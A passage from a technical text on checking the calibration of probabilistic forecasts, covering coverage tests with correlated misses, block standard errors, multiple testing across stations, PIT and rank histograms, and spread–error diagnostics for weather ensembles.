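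LR_uc = −2 ln { α^x (1 − α)^(N − x) / [a^x (1 − a)^(N − x)] }

The subscript stands for "unconditional coverage", another name for marginal coverage. If the nominal rate is right and the cases are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of tests. In large samples it nearly always agrees with the binomial test. Neither test uses the order of the misses, so 36 misses in a year give the same result whether they are scattered or all fall within six weeks.

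Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, added a test for clustering. It treats the sequence of hits and misses as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss today depends only on whether yesterday was a miss. Let n01 be the number of times that a miss followed a hit, n11 the number of times that a miss followed a miss, and so on. The miss rate is π01 = n01/(n00 + n01) after a hit, π11 = n11/(n10 + n11) after a miss, and π over all days. The test statistic is

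LR_ind = −2 ln { (1 − π)^(n00 + n10) π^(n01 + n11) / [(1 − π01)^n00 π01^n01 (1 − π11)^n10 π11^n11] }

The 5% critical value for LR_ind is also 3.84. Adding LR_uc and LR_ind gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99.

One station might have the following record over 360 pairs of consecutive days:

| | Hit on the next day | Miss on the next day | Miss rate |
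|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 308 | 16 | 4.9% |
| After a miss | 16 | 20 | 55.6% |

The overall miss rate is 36 out of 360, exactly the nominal 10%, so LR_uc is zero and Kupiec's test does not reject the forecast. But LR_ind is 57, because the intervals are too wide on days after a hit and far too narrow on days after a miss.

Whether clustered misses are a fault depends on what the forecaster knew when issuing each forecast. If each forecast comes out after the previous day's outcome, as in the example of the five wind stations, the forecaster could have widened the interval after a miss, so clustering shows that conditional coverage is wrong. If daily forecasts are made ten days ahead, the forecaster issues nine more before learning that the first one missed. Even ideal forecasts can then have misses that cluster over several days, and Christoffersen's test in its basic form doesn't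 apply. Simultaneous misses at several stations also don't show that the forecast for any one station was wrong, because the forecaster issued them all before learning of any miss.

The test can also overlook clustering because it compares only consecutive days. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, generalises it by comparing the miss rate when there was at least one miss in the previous k days with the miss rate when there was none. For daily financial data, Pajhede suggests a k of 5, 10 or 20. Because the chi-squared approximation can give the wrong false-alarm rate, Pajhede simulates many independent sequences with the correct miss rate and takes the critical values from those.

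### How correlation inflates the variance

Suppose 50 stations each have 365 forecasts, and the 90% intervals contain 88.5% of the 18,250 outcomes. If the cases were independent, the standard error would be 0.22 percentage points and z would be −6.8. LR_uc would be 44, more than ten times its critical value. Both tests would reject the stated coverage.

When hits at different stations are correlated, the share of stations covered varies more from day to day. For m stations whose hits have an average pairwise correlation r, the variance of this share is

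[α(1 − α)/m] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The second bracket is called the design effect in survey sampling, where people in the same household or classroom tend to give similar answers. With 50 stations and r = 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8.

Correlation between days has a similar effect. If hits on consecutive days have correlation 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day, the variance of a long-run average is larger by a factor of

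1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3.

Suppose also that the correlation is separable, meaning that the correlation between one station today and another tomorrow is the product of the spatial and temporal correlations. The variance is then 10.8 × 3 = 32.4 times its value under independence, and the effective sample size is 18,250/32.4, or about 563. The standard error rises to 1.26 points and z becomes −1.2, so chance could easily explain the shortfall.

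The conclusion depends heavily on the correlations:

| Correlation between stations | Correlation between consecutive days | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 18,250 | 0.22 | −6.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 6,083 | 0.38 | −3.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 1,763 | 0.71 | −2.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10.8 | 1,690 | 0.73 | −2.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 32.4 | 563 | 1.26 | −1.2 |

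Adding stations to the same region barely helps. With r = 0.2, the 50 stations carry as much information each day as 4.6 independent ones, and 1,000 would carry as much as 5.0. A longer record is more useful because it includes new weather conditions.

If these are next-day forecasts, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days is itself a fault, and Christoffersen's test would detect it. The average coverage would be compatible with 90%, but the conditional coverage would be wrong. Rejections by the simpler tests can also be ambiguous. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) points out that persistent positive correlation gives a test of unconditional coverage some power to detect dependence. The test may therefore reject because the misses cluster, even when the average coverage is right. Correlation between cases on the same date can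 have the same effect. In an application to loan defaults, *Validation of Default Probabilities* found that ignoring this correlation can lead a tester to reject forecasts that perform well.

Even a small average correlation matters when there are many places. On the global grid that Mariya studied, an average correlation of about 0.002 would be enough to explain the loss of almost three quarters of the effective sample size. Müller and Watson (2021), in *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference*, describe an average of 0.02 as fairly strong for economic data and 0.10 as very strong. With 500 locations, the design effect is 11 at 0.02 and 51 at 0.10. The example's value of 0.2 is most plausible for a small region where a single weather front can spoil every forecast.

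However, correlation can't explain every shortfall in coverage. Manokhin (2026), in *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, tested a neural forecaster called DeepNPTS on 380 forecast windows, each several steps long, from six datasets including electricity use and traffic. DeepNPTS's 95% intervals covered 66% of outcomes on average, and almost none in the worst tenth of windows. Misses clearly clustered within windows, but even if each window counts as a single case, the standard error of the average coverage is less than 2.5 percentage points, compared with a shortfall of 29 points.

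### Correlated hits and correlated errors

The correlation in these formulas is between hits, and it can be very different from the correlation between forecast errors. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives an example with pairs of scores between 0 and 1. In half the pairs the two scores are equal, and in the other half they add up to 1. The correlation between the scores is zero. But if a hit is a score below its 90% quantile, the correlation between hits is 0.44. A tester who used the correlation between scores would treat the two scores in each pair as independent and underestimate the variance of coverage by almost a third.

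Something similar happens in weather and finance when errors are similar in size but differ in direction. If all stations have large errors on stormy days, some too high and others too low, the errors may be uncorrelated even though the misses occur on the same days.

Interval hits (observations that fall inside their forecast intervals) can also be less correlated than the forecast errors. If two stations have normal errors with constant spread and a correlation of 0.55, the hits of their central 90% intervals have a correlation of only about 0.2.

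The correlation between hits also changes with the nominal level. In a collection of documents that Noonan analysed, the same 1,000 or so rows had an effective sample size of 217 for a threshold at the median and 621 for one at the 95th percentile. Testers therefore need a separate effective sample size for each nominal level, which they can estimate from how much the share of hits varies from day to day. In the example with 50 stations, the share of stations covered on a given day would have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points if the stations were independent, but 14 if r = 0.2.

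This check needs many dates. With many places but only a few dates, the tester must estimate the standard error from variation within each map. That estimate tends to be too small, because a weather front that lowers coverage everywhere changes the map's average but adds little variation around it. Müller and Watson assume a model in which correlation falls with distance, and choose the strongest correlation to allow for. They estimate the standard error from the patterns that vary most under that model, such as a contrast between two halves of the region. They then set a critical value large enough to keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for any correlation up to the chosen maximum.

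### Standard errors from blocks of time

With a long record, the tester can estimate the effect of correlation without specifying its form. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) do this in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* for intervals whose width is based on past errors. The forecaster sets aside n past cases, called the calibration set, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of their absolute errors fall below. For each of the next m cases, called the test period, the interval extends from the point forecast by this cutoff in both directions.

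Coverage in the test period varies for two reasons. The test period may be unusually easy or hard to predict, and so may the calibration period, in which case the cutoff is too small or too large for everything that follows. The standard error has to allow for both:

1. Mark each case in the calibration set as 1 if its absolute error is at or below the cutoff, and 0 otherwise.
2. Divide this sequence into B consecutive blocks of ℓ cases. In their simulations, Zhai and colleagues set ℓ to n^(2/3), which gives eight blocks of 64 cases when n is 512.
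3. Average the marks in each block to get its coverage.
4. Calculate the variance of the B block averages, and multiply it by ℓ to get an estimate of σ². The blocks keep neighbouring cases together, so their averages vary more if misses cluster.
5. Calculate the standard error, σ√(1/n + 1/m).
6. Divide the difference between observed and nominal coverage by the standard error, and compare the result with ±1.96.

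For independent cases, σ² is α(1 − α). The 1/n term is the uncertainty from the calibration set. If that set is as long as the test period, it increases the standard error by a factor of √2. In the example with 50 stations, fitting the widths on the previous year's errors would raise the standard error from 1.26 to 1.79 points. If the intervals come straight from an ensemble, with no fitted cutoff, the 1/n term disappears and the blocks come from the test period.

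With only a few blocks, the estimate of σ² is uncertain, so ±1.96 is too narrow. Zhai and colleagues replace 1.96 with a critical value from Student's t distribution, multiplied by √(B/(B − 1)), where B is the number of blocks. For eight blocks, this gives ±2.53.

They tested the method on two simulated series in which the errors are uncorrelated but large errors cluster. One was an ARCH process, in which a large error today makes a large one tomorrow more likely. In the other, a stochastic volatility process, the typical size of the errors drifts slowly. The nominal coverage was correct, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected it about 5% of the time:

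| Standard error and critical value | ARCH, n = 512 | Stochastic volatility, n = 512 | ARCH, n = 524,288 | Stochastic volatility, n = 524,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for independent cases | 14.4% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 32.1% |
| Blocks, ±1.96 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Blocks, Student's t | 4.8% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |

The formula for independent cases did not improve with more data, because its standard error is too small by the same factor at every sample size. The block method with the t correction worked well even with 512 cases.

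Zhai and colleagues study single series, but the calculation extends to a network of stations. The tester replaces the 0 or 1 for each date with the share of stations covered on that date. This keeps all stations from the same day together, so the block averages reflect the correlation between stations as well as between days. A single year is short for this purpose, since it gives seven blocks of 51 days, with a critical value of ±2.64.

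### Very persistent errors

The block method relies on correlations falling quickly enough for their sum to be finite. In a series with long memory, they fall so slowly that the sum grows without limit. The uncertainty in coverage then shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/√n as the record gets longer, and the coverage error may not be normally distributed.

This effect is surprisingly large. In the most persistent series Zhai and colleagues simulated, with over a million cases each for calibration and testing, coverage ranged from 84.3% to 94.0% across the middle 95% of runs, even though the nominal level of 90% was correct.

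For such series they use block sampling, which repeats the calibration and coverage test on many shorter stretches of the calibration set. Each repetition fits a cutoff on b consecutive cases and measures coverage on the cases immediately after them, keeping the same ratio of calibration to test length as in the real problem. Sliding the starting point along the record gives a distribution of coverage errors for short periods.

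These errors are larger than those of the full period, so the tester must scale them down. The right factor depends on how persistent the forecast errors are. To estimate this, Zhai and colleagues compare the variance of summed errors over blocks of length h and 2h. Doubling the length doubles the variance if the errors are independent and more than doubles it if they are persistent. The test rejects the nominal coverage if the observed coverage error lies outside the middle 95% of the rescaled distribution.

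In the most persistent series, with over a million cases, block sampling rejected correct coverage in 5.7% of tests. Two standard methods for correlated data, the moving-block bootstrap and a normal approximation with a correlation-adjusted variance, each did so in about 44%. Block sampling wrongly rejected more often with shorter records, in 13.9% of tests with 4,096 cases and 9.9% with 16,384. The theory behind block sampling also assumes normally distributed errors whose behaviour doesn't change over time.

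### The New England electricity study

Zhai and colleagues applied block sampling to day-ahead forecasts of hourly electricity demand in New England. They used 8,760 hours from 2023 to correct the published forecasts for the time of day, weekends and the season. They used the following 8,760 hours to set a cutoff of 549 megawatts, and kept it fixed for the test year, 2025. The intervals contained the actual demand in 7,987 of the 8,758 hours with data, or 91.2%. Counting the two missing hours as hits or as misses barely changed this percentage.

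| Method | 95% range for coverage if the nominal 90% is correct | p-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming exchangeable hours | 89.1%–90.9% | about 0.009 | Reject |
| Block sampling | 84.4%–93.5% | 0.56 | Do not reject |

Exchangeability means that the order of the cases carries no information, and here it gives the same standard error as independence. Hourly demand errors clearly violate it, because a heat wave can make the forecasts wrong for days. Zhai and colleagues also measured persistence in 280 overlapping windows of the calibration year, and every estimate indicated long memory. The observed coverage is well inside the range from block sampling, which is about five times as wide as the range under exchangeability.

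This is good evidence that the first test was misleading. Block sampling rejected too often in simulations with a shorter and a longer record than this one, so its known bias is towards false alarms, yet it did not reject here. The result is weaker evidence that the intervals are calibrated, because the test would have accepted any coverage from 84.4% to 93.5%. Its blocks are also less than 18 days long, so they may not capture differences between whole seasons.

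### Testing every location

Average coverage over a network can look correct even when coverage is too high at some stations and too low at others, so testers often repeat the test at each station and map the results. If all 50 stations are calibrated and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 2.5 stations will fail on average. On a grid of 2,048 calibrated cells, the average is about 102 failures.

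Many more calibrated stations fail if the tests ignore correlation in time. With the temporal inflation factor of 3 from the earlier example, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 26%, so about 13 of the 50 calibrated stations would fail. Each station's test therefore needs a correction for correlated days before any correction for the number of stations.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real faults. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged stations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k/M times the chosen rate, and flags the stations with the k smallest p-values.

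Suppose that ten stations have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.09, 0.21, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.81. With a false discovery rate of 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds rise in steps of 0.005, from 0.005 for the smallest p-value to 0.050 for the largest. The fourth p-value is below its threshold of 0.020 and all later ones are above theirs, so the procedure flags the first four stations. Uncorrected tests at the 5% level would flag five, and Bonferroni's correction would flag two.

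The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive dependence, which is usual among neighbouring stations. But it holds only on average over many possible records. In any one record, correlated stations tend to give false alarms together, and the resulting patch on the map can look like a real regional fault. To guard against this, the tester can test large regions chosen in advance or check whether the same patch appears in a second period.

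A station can also pass the test even though its forecasts are miscalibrated. After the correction for correlated days, a year at one station counts as about 122 independent cases, which gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. If the true coverage there is 86%, the test will detect the shortfall only about a third of the time. Corrections for multiple testing lower that chance further, so a map may show no flagged stations only because the record is short.

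Bank regulation shows how this mistake can be built into a rule. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (Lopez, 1999) describes the system that US supervisors adopted in 1998. They count the days out of 250 on which a bank's loss exceeds its 99% value-at-risk. They place a model with four or fewer such days in the green zone and treat it as "acceptably accurate". A correct model has 2.5 of these days on average. But a model whose forecast is exceeded twice as often as stated still has a 44% chance of reaching the green zone, if the days are independent. Lopez's simulations also found that the standard tests can have low power, and so often pass inaccurate models.

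A better way to support a claim of calibration is to set a tolerance for coverage error beforehand, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. In the example with 50 stations, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 86% to 91%. If the tolerance is 2 points either side of 90%, the data don't establish that coverage is acceptable, although the ordinary test did not reject 90% coverage. Even if the observed coverage were exactly 90%, the interval would fit within the tolerance only with an effective sample size of about 860, or just over a year and a half of forecasts.

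## Reading PIT histograms, rank histograms and spread–error comparisons

A coverage test checks one nominal level at a time. A histogram of PIT values checks every level together, and its shape can suggest what is wrong with the forecasts. For ensembles, testers can plot a histogram of the outcome's rank among the members, or compare the ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. These checks are quick, but opposite faults can cancel in all of them, so forecasts can pass without being calibrated in any particular situation.

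### From an outcome to a PIT value

The PIT value is F(y), the forecast's cumulative distribution function evaluated at the outcome y. Station A's forecast was a normal distribution with mean 8 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s, and the outcome was 9 m/s. That is half a standard deviation above the mean, so the PIT value is Φ(0.5) = 0.69. The other four stations have PIT values of 0.98, 0.34, 0.50 and 0.09. An outcome falls inside the central 90% interval if its PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so only station B's outcome, with a PIT value of 0.98, fell outside.

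If a forecast distribution is correct, the outcome has a 20% chance of falling at or below the 20% quantile, which corresponds to a PIT value of 0.2 or less. The same holds at every level, so PIT values from correct forecasts are uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Ten or twenty bins are usually enough. With twenty, the share of PIT values in the 18 central bins is the coverage of the central 90% intervals, and the share in the 10 central bins is the coverage of the central 50% intervals.

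The PIT needs an adjustment for counts and rainfall. Suppose a district's forecast for new cases is a Poisson distribution with mean 3, which puts the probability of two or fewer cases at 0.42 and of three or fewer at 0.65. If three cases occur, F(3) is 0.65, but always using F(y) as the PIT value would pile the values up at a few points. The randomised PIT instead draws a number uniformly between F(y − 1) and F(y), here between 0.42 and 0.65. *Empirical Validation of a New Data Product from the Interstellar Boundary Explorer* (2023) uses this rule for satellite counts, with a lower limit of 0 when the count is zero. Similarly, if a rainfall forecast gives a 60% chance of no rain and the day is dry, the PIT value is a random draw between 0 and 0.6.

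The random draw adds noise, so two testers can get slightly different histograms from the same data. To avoid this, they can spread each case over the bins its range covers. The district's case would add 0.34 to the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.45 to the next bin and 0.21 to the one after. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that this is equivalent to averaging over infinitely many random draws and gives tests more power.

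For an ensemble, the tester sorts the members and finds where the outcome falls among them. Seven of station A's ten members were below the outcome of 9 m/s, so the outcome has rank 8 out of 11. In a calibrated ensemble the outcome behaves like one more member, so each rank has probability 1/11. If the outcome ties with members, as often happens with rainfall on dry days, the tester picks at random among the tied positions. Multivariate versions of the rank extend the method to whole maps and sequences.

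### What the shapes suggest

A U shape, with too many outcomes near 0 and 1, suggests that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle suggests that they are too wide. In the earlier example where the stated standard deviation was two thirds of the RMSE, the two outermost of twenty bins would hold 27% of outcomes instead of 10%. If the stated standard deviation were a third larger than the RMSE, they would hold only 3%.

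A sloped histogram suggests bias. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated outcomes with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and forecasts with the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.5. Because the forecasts are too high, outcomes tend to have low PIT values. About 22% fall in the lowest tenth of the PIT range and 4% in the highest tenth.

In *SimCast-S2S*, Dang and Mamalakis (2026) compare ECMWF's operational system with their neural model, which generates 100-member ensembles of rainfall three to four weeks ahead. Over 2021–2025, the neural model had a slightly lower MAE (0.0130 standard deviations compared with 0.0132) and a better CRPS relative to climatology in every season, both in the tropics and outside them. Both systems had U-shaped PIT histograms, and despite its better scores, the neural model's was further from flat globally. It was flatter than ECMWF's in the tropics but less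 flat outside them. Dang and Mamalakis note that the comparison may not be equal, because ECMWF's forecasts may have had statistical corrections that theirs lacked.

Chance alone makes histograms uneven. In the 50-station example, the effective sample size was about 563. With ten bins, each bar then has a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points, so bars between 7.5% and 12.5% are unremarkable. Formal tests of flatness must allow for correlation, just as coverage tests must. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) adapts a standard chi-squared test for ranks that are correlated in time. The correlation between successive PIT values is also worth plotting. PIT values from ideal forecasts made k steps ahead can be correlated only when they are fewer than k steps apart.

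With very large samples, a test can reject forecasts for errors too small to see in a histogram. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen fitted several types of distribution to 300 training values per case and tested them against normally distributed outcomes. With 1,000 cases, only one type had a histogram that looked clearly miscalibrated, although the chi-squared test rejected two others. With a million cases, the test rejected even the normal forecasts, even though their histogram looked flat and their only error came from estimating the mean and standard deviation.

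The familiar shapes can also have other causes. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that when a model is tested on outcomes it was trained on, its forecasts move towards those outcomes and the PIT values move towards 0.5. This can produce a hump or hide a U shape, which is another reason to test on later data.

Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that a U shape can come from bias that changes with the situation. Suppose a forecaster always states the correct standard deviation of 1, but the forecast mean is 1 too high on half the days and 1 too low on the others. The histograms for the two sets of days slope in opposite directions, and combining them produces a U. About 26% of outcomes fall outside the 90% intervals, almost the same as for the forecaster who stated two thirds of the right width. Widening the intervals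 would fix the coverage in both cases, but here it is better to find out which days have which bias.

### Four forecasters with almost flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues tested how much one can conclude from a flat histogram by adding two forecasters to the ideal and climatological ones described earlier. The outcome on each of 10,000 occasions again comes from a normal distribution with mean μ, the current state of the atmosphere, and variance 1.

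The "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on μ and the other centred 1 above or below it, with the direction chosen at random. "Hamill's forecaster" follows an example in Hamill's 2001 paper. A head forecaster randomly assigns each day's forecast to one of three students. One student's forecasts are 0.5 too high, another's are 0.5 too low, and the third's have the right centre but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

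| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

All four PIT histograms looked flat. The unfocused forecaster's PIT values are exactly uniform in the long run. Suppose the forecast's quantile at some level p is μ + x on days when the extra component is above μ. On days when the extra component is below μ, the whole forecast distribution is 1 lower, so the same quantile is μ + x − 1. The outcome falls below the quantile with probability Φ(x) on the first kind of day and Φ(x − 1) on the second. The average of these two probabilities is p, by the definition of the mixture's quantile.

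For Hamill's forecaster, the cancellation is only approximate. The 90% intervals of the two biased students cover 86% of outcomes and those of the third cover 97%, for an average of 89.4%. At every level p, the long-run share of PIT values at or below p differs from p by at most 0.0032. Although every forecast is wrong, a tester would need a very large sample to detect this deviation.

Gneiting and colleagues distinguish probabilistic, marginal and exceedance calibration. They found no obvious way to check exceedance calibration from forecasts and outcomes, but testers can check the other two. Probabilistic calibration means that PIT values are uniform. Marginal calibration means that the average of all the forecast distributions equals the distribution of all the outcomes, or in weather terms, that the forecasts have the right climate. (Marginal coverage, despite the similar name, concerns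 intervals and is closer to probabilistic calibration.) To check marginal calibration, the tester averages the forecast probabilities of values at or below each threshold, subtracts the observed frequency of such values and plots the difference, which should stay close to zero.

In the simulation, the outcomes have a variance of 2 over all occasions. The average forecast distribution has the same variance for the ideal and climatological forecasters, but 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's. On average, the unfocused forecaster assigns a 2.9% chance to values above 3, which occur 1.7% of the time. The marginal calibration plot revealed both faults.

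A forecaster can also have the right climate and fail on PIT values. In another of the paper's examples, the forecaster gets the sign of μ wrong, issuing a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1. Because μ is positive as often as negative, the average forecast distribution exactly matches the distribution of outcomes, but the 90% intervals cover only 54% of outcomes. Both checks are therefore worth running, but passing both doesn't show that a forecast is informative, since the climatological forecaster does so with the widest intervals in the table.

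### Comparing spread with error

With an ensemble, a tester can also ask whether the spread is as large as the errors it should describe. Suppose that, given today's information, the outcome and the n members are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The outcome then varies around the centre of the distribution with variance σ², and the ensemble mean varies around it with variance σ²/n. Adding the two gives

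expected squared error of the ensemble mean = (n + 1)/n × expected ensemble variance.

The ensemble variance here is the sum of squared departures from the ensemble mean, divided by n − 1. For ten members with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the expected squared error is 1.1 × 4 = 4.4, which corresponds to an RMSE of 2.1 m/s. With 50 members, the factor of 1.1 falls to 1.02. Testers should average the variances over all cases before taking the square root, because averaging the standard deviations gives a smaller value for the spread.

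Forecasters usually call an ensemble underdispersed if the error exceeds the corrected spread and overdispersed if the spread exceeds the error. But a constant bias adds its square to the mean squared error, so a biased ensemble can look underdispersed. Subtracting the squared bias can remove this effect. The bias needs to be estimated separately for each location, because a warm bias in one region would otherwise offset a cold bias in another.

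Measurement errors have the same effect. If they are independent of the forecasts and have variance σₒ², they add σₒ² to the squared error, which the tester has to subtract. Suppose the ten-member ensemble has a squared error of 5.0 against measured winds, and the anemometer errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s. Subtracting 0.64 leaves 4.36, close to the expected 4.4. Without the correction, the ensemble would look underdispersed.

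Rank histograms need a different correction, which is to add simulated observation error to the ensemble members. Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, simulated a perfect 51-member ensemble with a simple chaotic model. When they added a small random error to the outcomes, the rank histogram became strongly U-shaped. When they also added random errors of the same size to the members, the histogram became flat again. In a separate experiment with an ensemble that really was too narrow, the U shape remained after the correction.

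Saetra and colleagues compared ECMWF's 51-member ensemble forecasts of ocean wave height with almost three years of buoy measurements. If an ensemble of this size is calibrated, the outcome should fall outside the range of its members 2/52, or 3.8%, of the time. For forecasts three days ahead, more than 25% of the measurements fell outside. After they added estimated measurement errors to the members, this dropped to less than 10%, so much of the apparent underdispersion was due to errors in the buoy measurements. The correction matters most at short lead times, when forecast errors are small. It depends on a good estimate of the measurement error, because too high an estimate can hide underdispersion.

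### Why equal spread and error do not establish reliability

Dirkson and Buehner prove that spread can equal error in an unreliable ensemble, even without any mean bias. They start from a stricter requirement called exchangeability, which means that swapping the outcome with any member would leave their joint distribution unchanged. For means, variances and covariances, this gives three conditions at each place and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks):

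1. The members and the truth have the same average.
2. They vary by the same amount from day to day.
3. A member is as closely related to the truth as it is to another member.

Let σx² be the variance of a single member over all dates and σy² the variance of the truth. Let Cxx be the covariance between two members, Cxy the covariance between a member and the truth, and b the mean bias. Members share the variation measured by Cxx, and the rest is spread, so

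expected ensemble variance = σx² − Cxx.

Expanding the square of the difference between the ensemble mean and the truth gives

expected squared error = (σx² − Cxx)/n + σy² + Cxx − 2Cxy + b².

Multiplying the first expression by (n + 1)/n and subtracting the second leaves

spread − error = (σx² − σy²) − 2(Cxx − Cxy) − b².

The three conditions require each of these terms to be zero, but spread equals error whenever the terms add up to zero. For example, if there is no mean bias, spread can equal error even when members vary too much from day to day, as long as the excess variance is twice the excess covariance between members.

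Take a large ensemble with no bias. The truth has variance 1, each member has variance 1.21, the correlation between a member and the truth is 0.7, and the correlation between two members is 0.723. Then:

- Cxy = 0.7 × √1.21 = 0.770
- Cxx = 0.723 × 1.21 = 0.875
- Spread variance = 1.21 − 0.875 = 0.335
- Squared error = 1 + 0.875 − 2 × 0.770 = 0.335

If everything is normally distributed, the PIT histogram is flat too, because the truth differs from the ensemble mean by a normal error whose variance, 0.335, equals the forecast variance. Coverage pooled over all dates is therefore correct at every nominal level.

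However, the forecasts are too extreme. On average, the truth departs from its climate mean by only 0.770/0.875, or 88%, of the ensemble mean's departure. When the ensemble mean is 2, the truth averages 1.76. On such days, 10% of outcomes fall below the 90% interval and 2% above it, instead of 5% on each side. The truth exceeds 1.645 on one day in twenty overall. On days when the ensemble mean is 2, the ensemble gives this event a 73% chance, but the real chance is 58%. A reliability diagram, which compares the stated probability of an event with how often it occurs, can detect this.

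Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in simulations of 100,000 forecasts with 50 members. In one simulation, the members had four times the variance of the truth, and in another they had 0.6 times. The rank histogram was flat in both. When the ensemble mean was far from climate, the truth typically fell among the least extreme members in the first simulation and among the most extreme in the second.

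They propose replacing the spread–error comparison with three statistics, one for each condition:

| Statistic | Calculation | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | Members' mean minus observed mean | 0 |
| Variance bias | Members' variance minus observed variance | 0.21 |
| Predictability bias | Member–member correlation minus member–truth correlation | 0.023 |

To allow for measurement error, the tester subtracts its variance from the observed variance in the second and third statistics. The tester keeps the statistics separate, so faults can't cancel. But these statistics require longer records than the spread–error comparison may seem to need. With 100 independent dates, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 14%, so a 21% excess could easily go unnoticed.

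Dirkson and Buehner also found this balance of errors in an operational system, the 20-member global ensemble of Canada's weather service. They examined five-day forecasts of temperature about 750 m above sea level over North America, from 12 July to 12 September. In a large part of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied substantially more from day to day than the actual temperatures did. After they removed the mean bias, spread minus error was statistically consistent with zero and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still gave too high a probability to unusually warm days. This example shows that the problem occurs in practice, but it covers only one variable and two months, so it doesn't show that the problem is common.

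### When more spread makes a forecast worse

When the error is larger than the spread, weather centres often add spread, which they call inflation. Dirkson and Buehner show how this can go wrong with an ensemble whose members have the right correlations but twice the standard deviation of the truth. The truth has variance 1, each member has variance 4, and the correlation is 0.9 both between members and between each member and the truth. For a large ensemble, the spread variance is 0.4 and the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is 1.0. The rank histogram is U-shaped, which is usually read as a sign of underdispersion.

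| Forecast | Variance of a member | Spread variance | Squared error of the mean | Member–member correlation | Member–truth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After adding random noise to each member | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| After halving each member's departure from climate | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding noise makes spread equal to error and flattens the histogram, but it increases the excess variance and weakens both correlations. Halving the departures satisfies all three conditions and reduces the spread. The inflated ensemble has ten times the variance of the properly corrected one, so its intervals are more than three times as wide.

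Inflation is still right when the members and the truth have the same day-to-day variance and the error is larger than the spread. Dirkson and Buehner also find that an ensemble with more spread than error generally needs less spread. The ambiguous case is an ensemble that looks underdispersed but has the wrong climate variance, so forecasters should check that variance before they add spread.

### Opposite faults that cancel in averages

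The three statistics are averages over dates, so they can hide faults that vary from day to day. The earlier forecaster who states the same standard deviation on settled and unsettled days gives intervals that are too wide on settled days and too narrow on unsettled ones. An ensemble drawn from those forecasts would still satisfy all three conditions over the whole record. Pooling variables, spatial scales or lead times can hide faults in the same way.

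Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, measured how much cancels in FourCastNet 3, a neural weather model that produces ensembles. They used 30-member forecasts from 60 start dates in 2022, and divided the results by eight weather variables, eight spatial scales, 28 lead times up to a week, and two states of the large-scale flow. This gives 3,584 groups. In each group they calculated

C = log(mean squared error) − log(mean ensemble variance),

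after multiplying the variance by (n + 1)/n. A positive C means too little spread and a negative C too much.

C was 0.15 or more in 1,464 groups, where the spread was at least 7% too small. It was −0.15 or less in 1,267 groups, where the spread was at least 8% too large. These errors would mostly cancel in an average over all groups. For example, for the west–east wind about 5.5 km up, at one spatial scale, C was +0.224 two days ahead (spread 11% too small) and −0.196 five and a half days ahead (spread 10% too large), but the average of the two values is almost zero.

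Some of these gaps could be due to chance, especially at the largest scales, where each map contains few independent weather features and only 60 start dates cover two flow states. But there is too little spread at large scales and too much at the smallest, a pattern that chance would not easily produce.

To summarise the groups without letting positive and negative values of C cancel, testers can average its absolute value or take its root mean square. The root mean square was 0.435 for FourCastNet 3, which corresponds to spread that is too large or too small by a factor of about 1.24. Within each group, the tester has to average over dates before comparing spread with error, because even a perfect ensemble has large errors on some days and small ones on others. The tester should discard the signs and combine the groups only after that comparison.

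### Splitting the cases without selecting on the outcome

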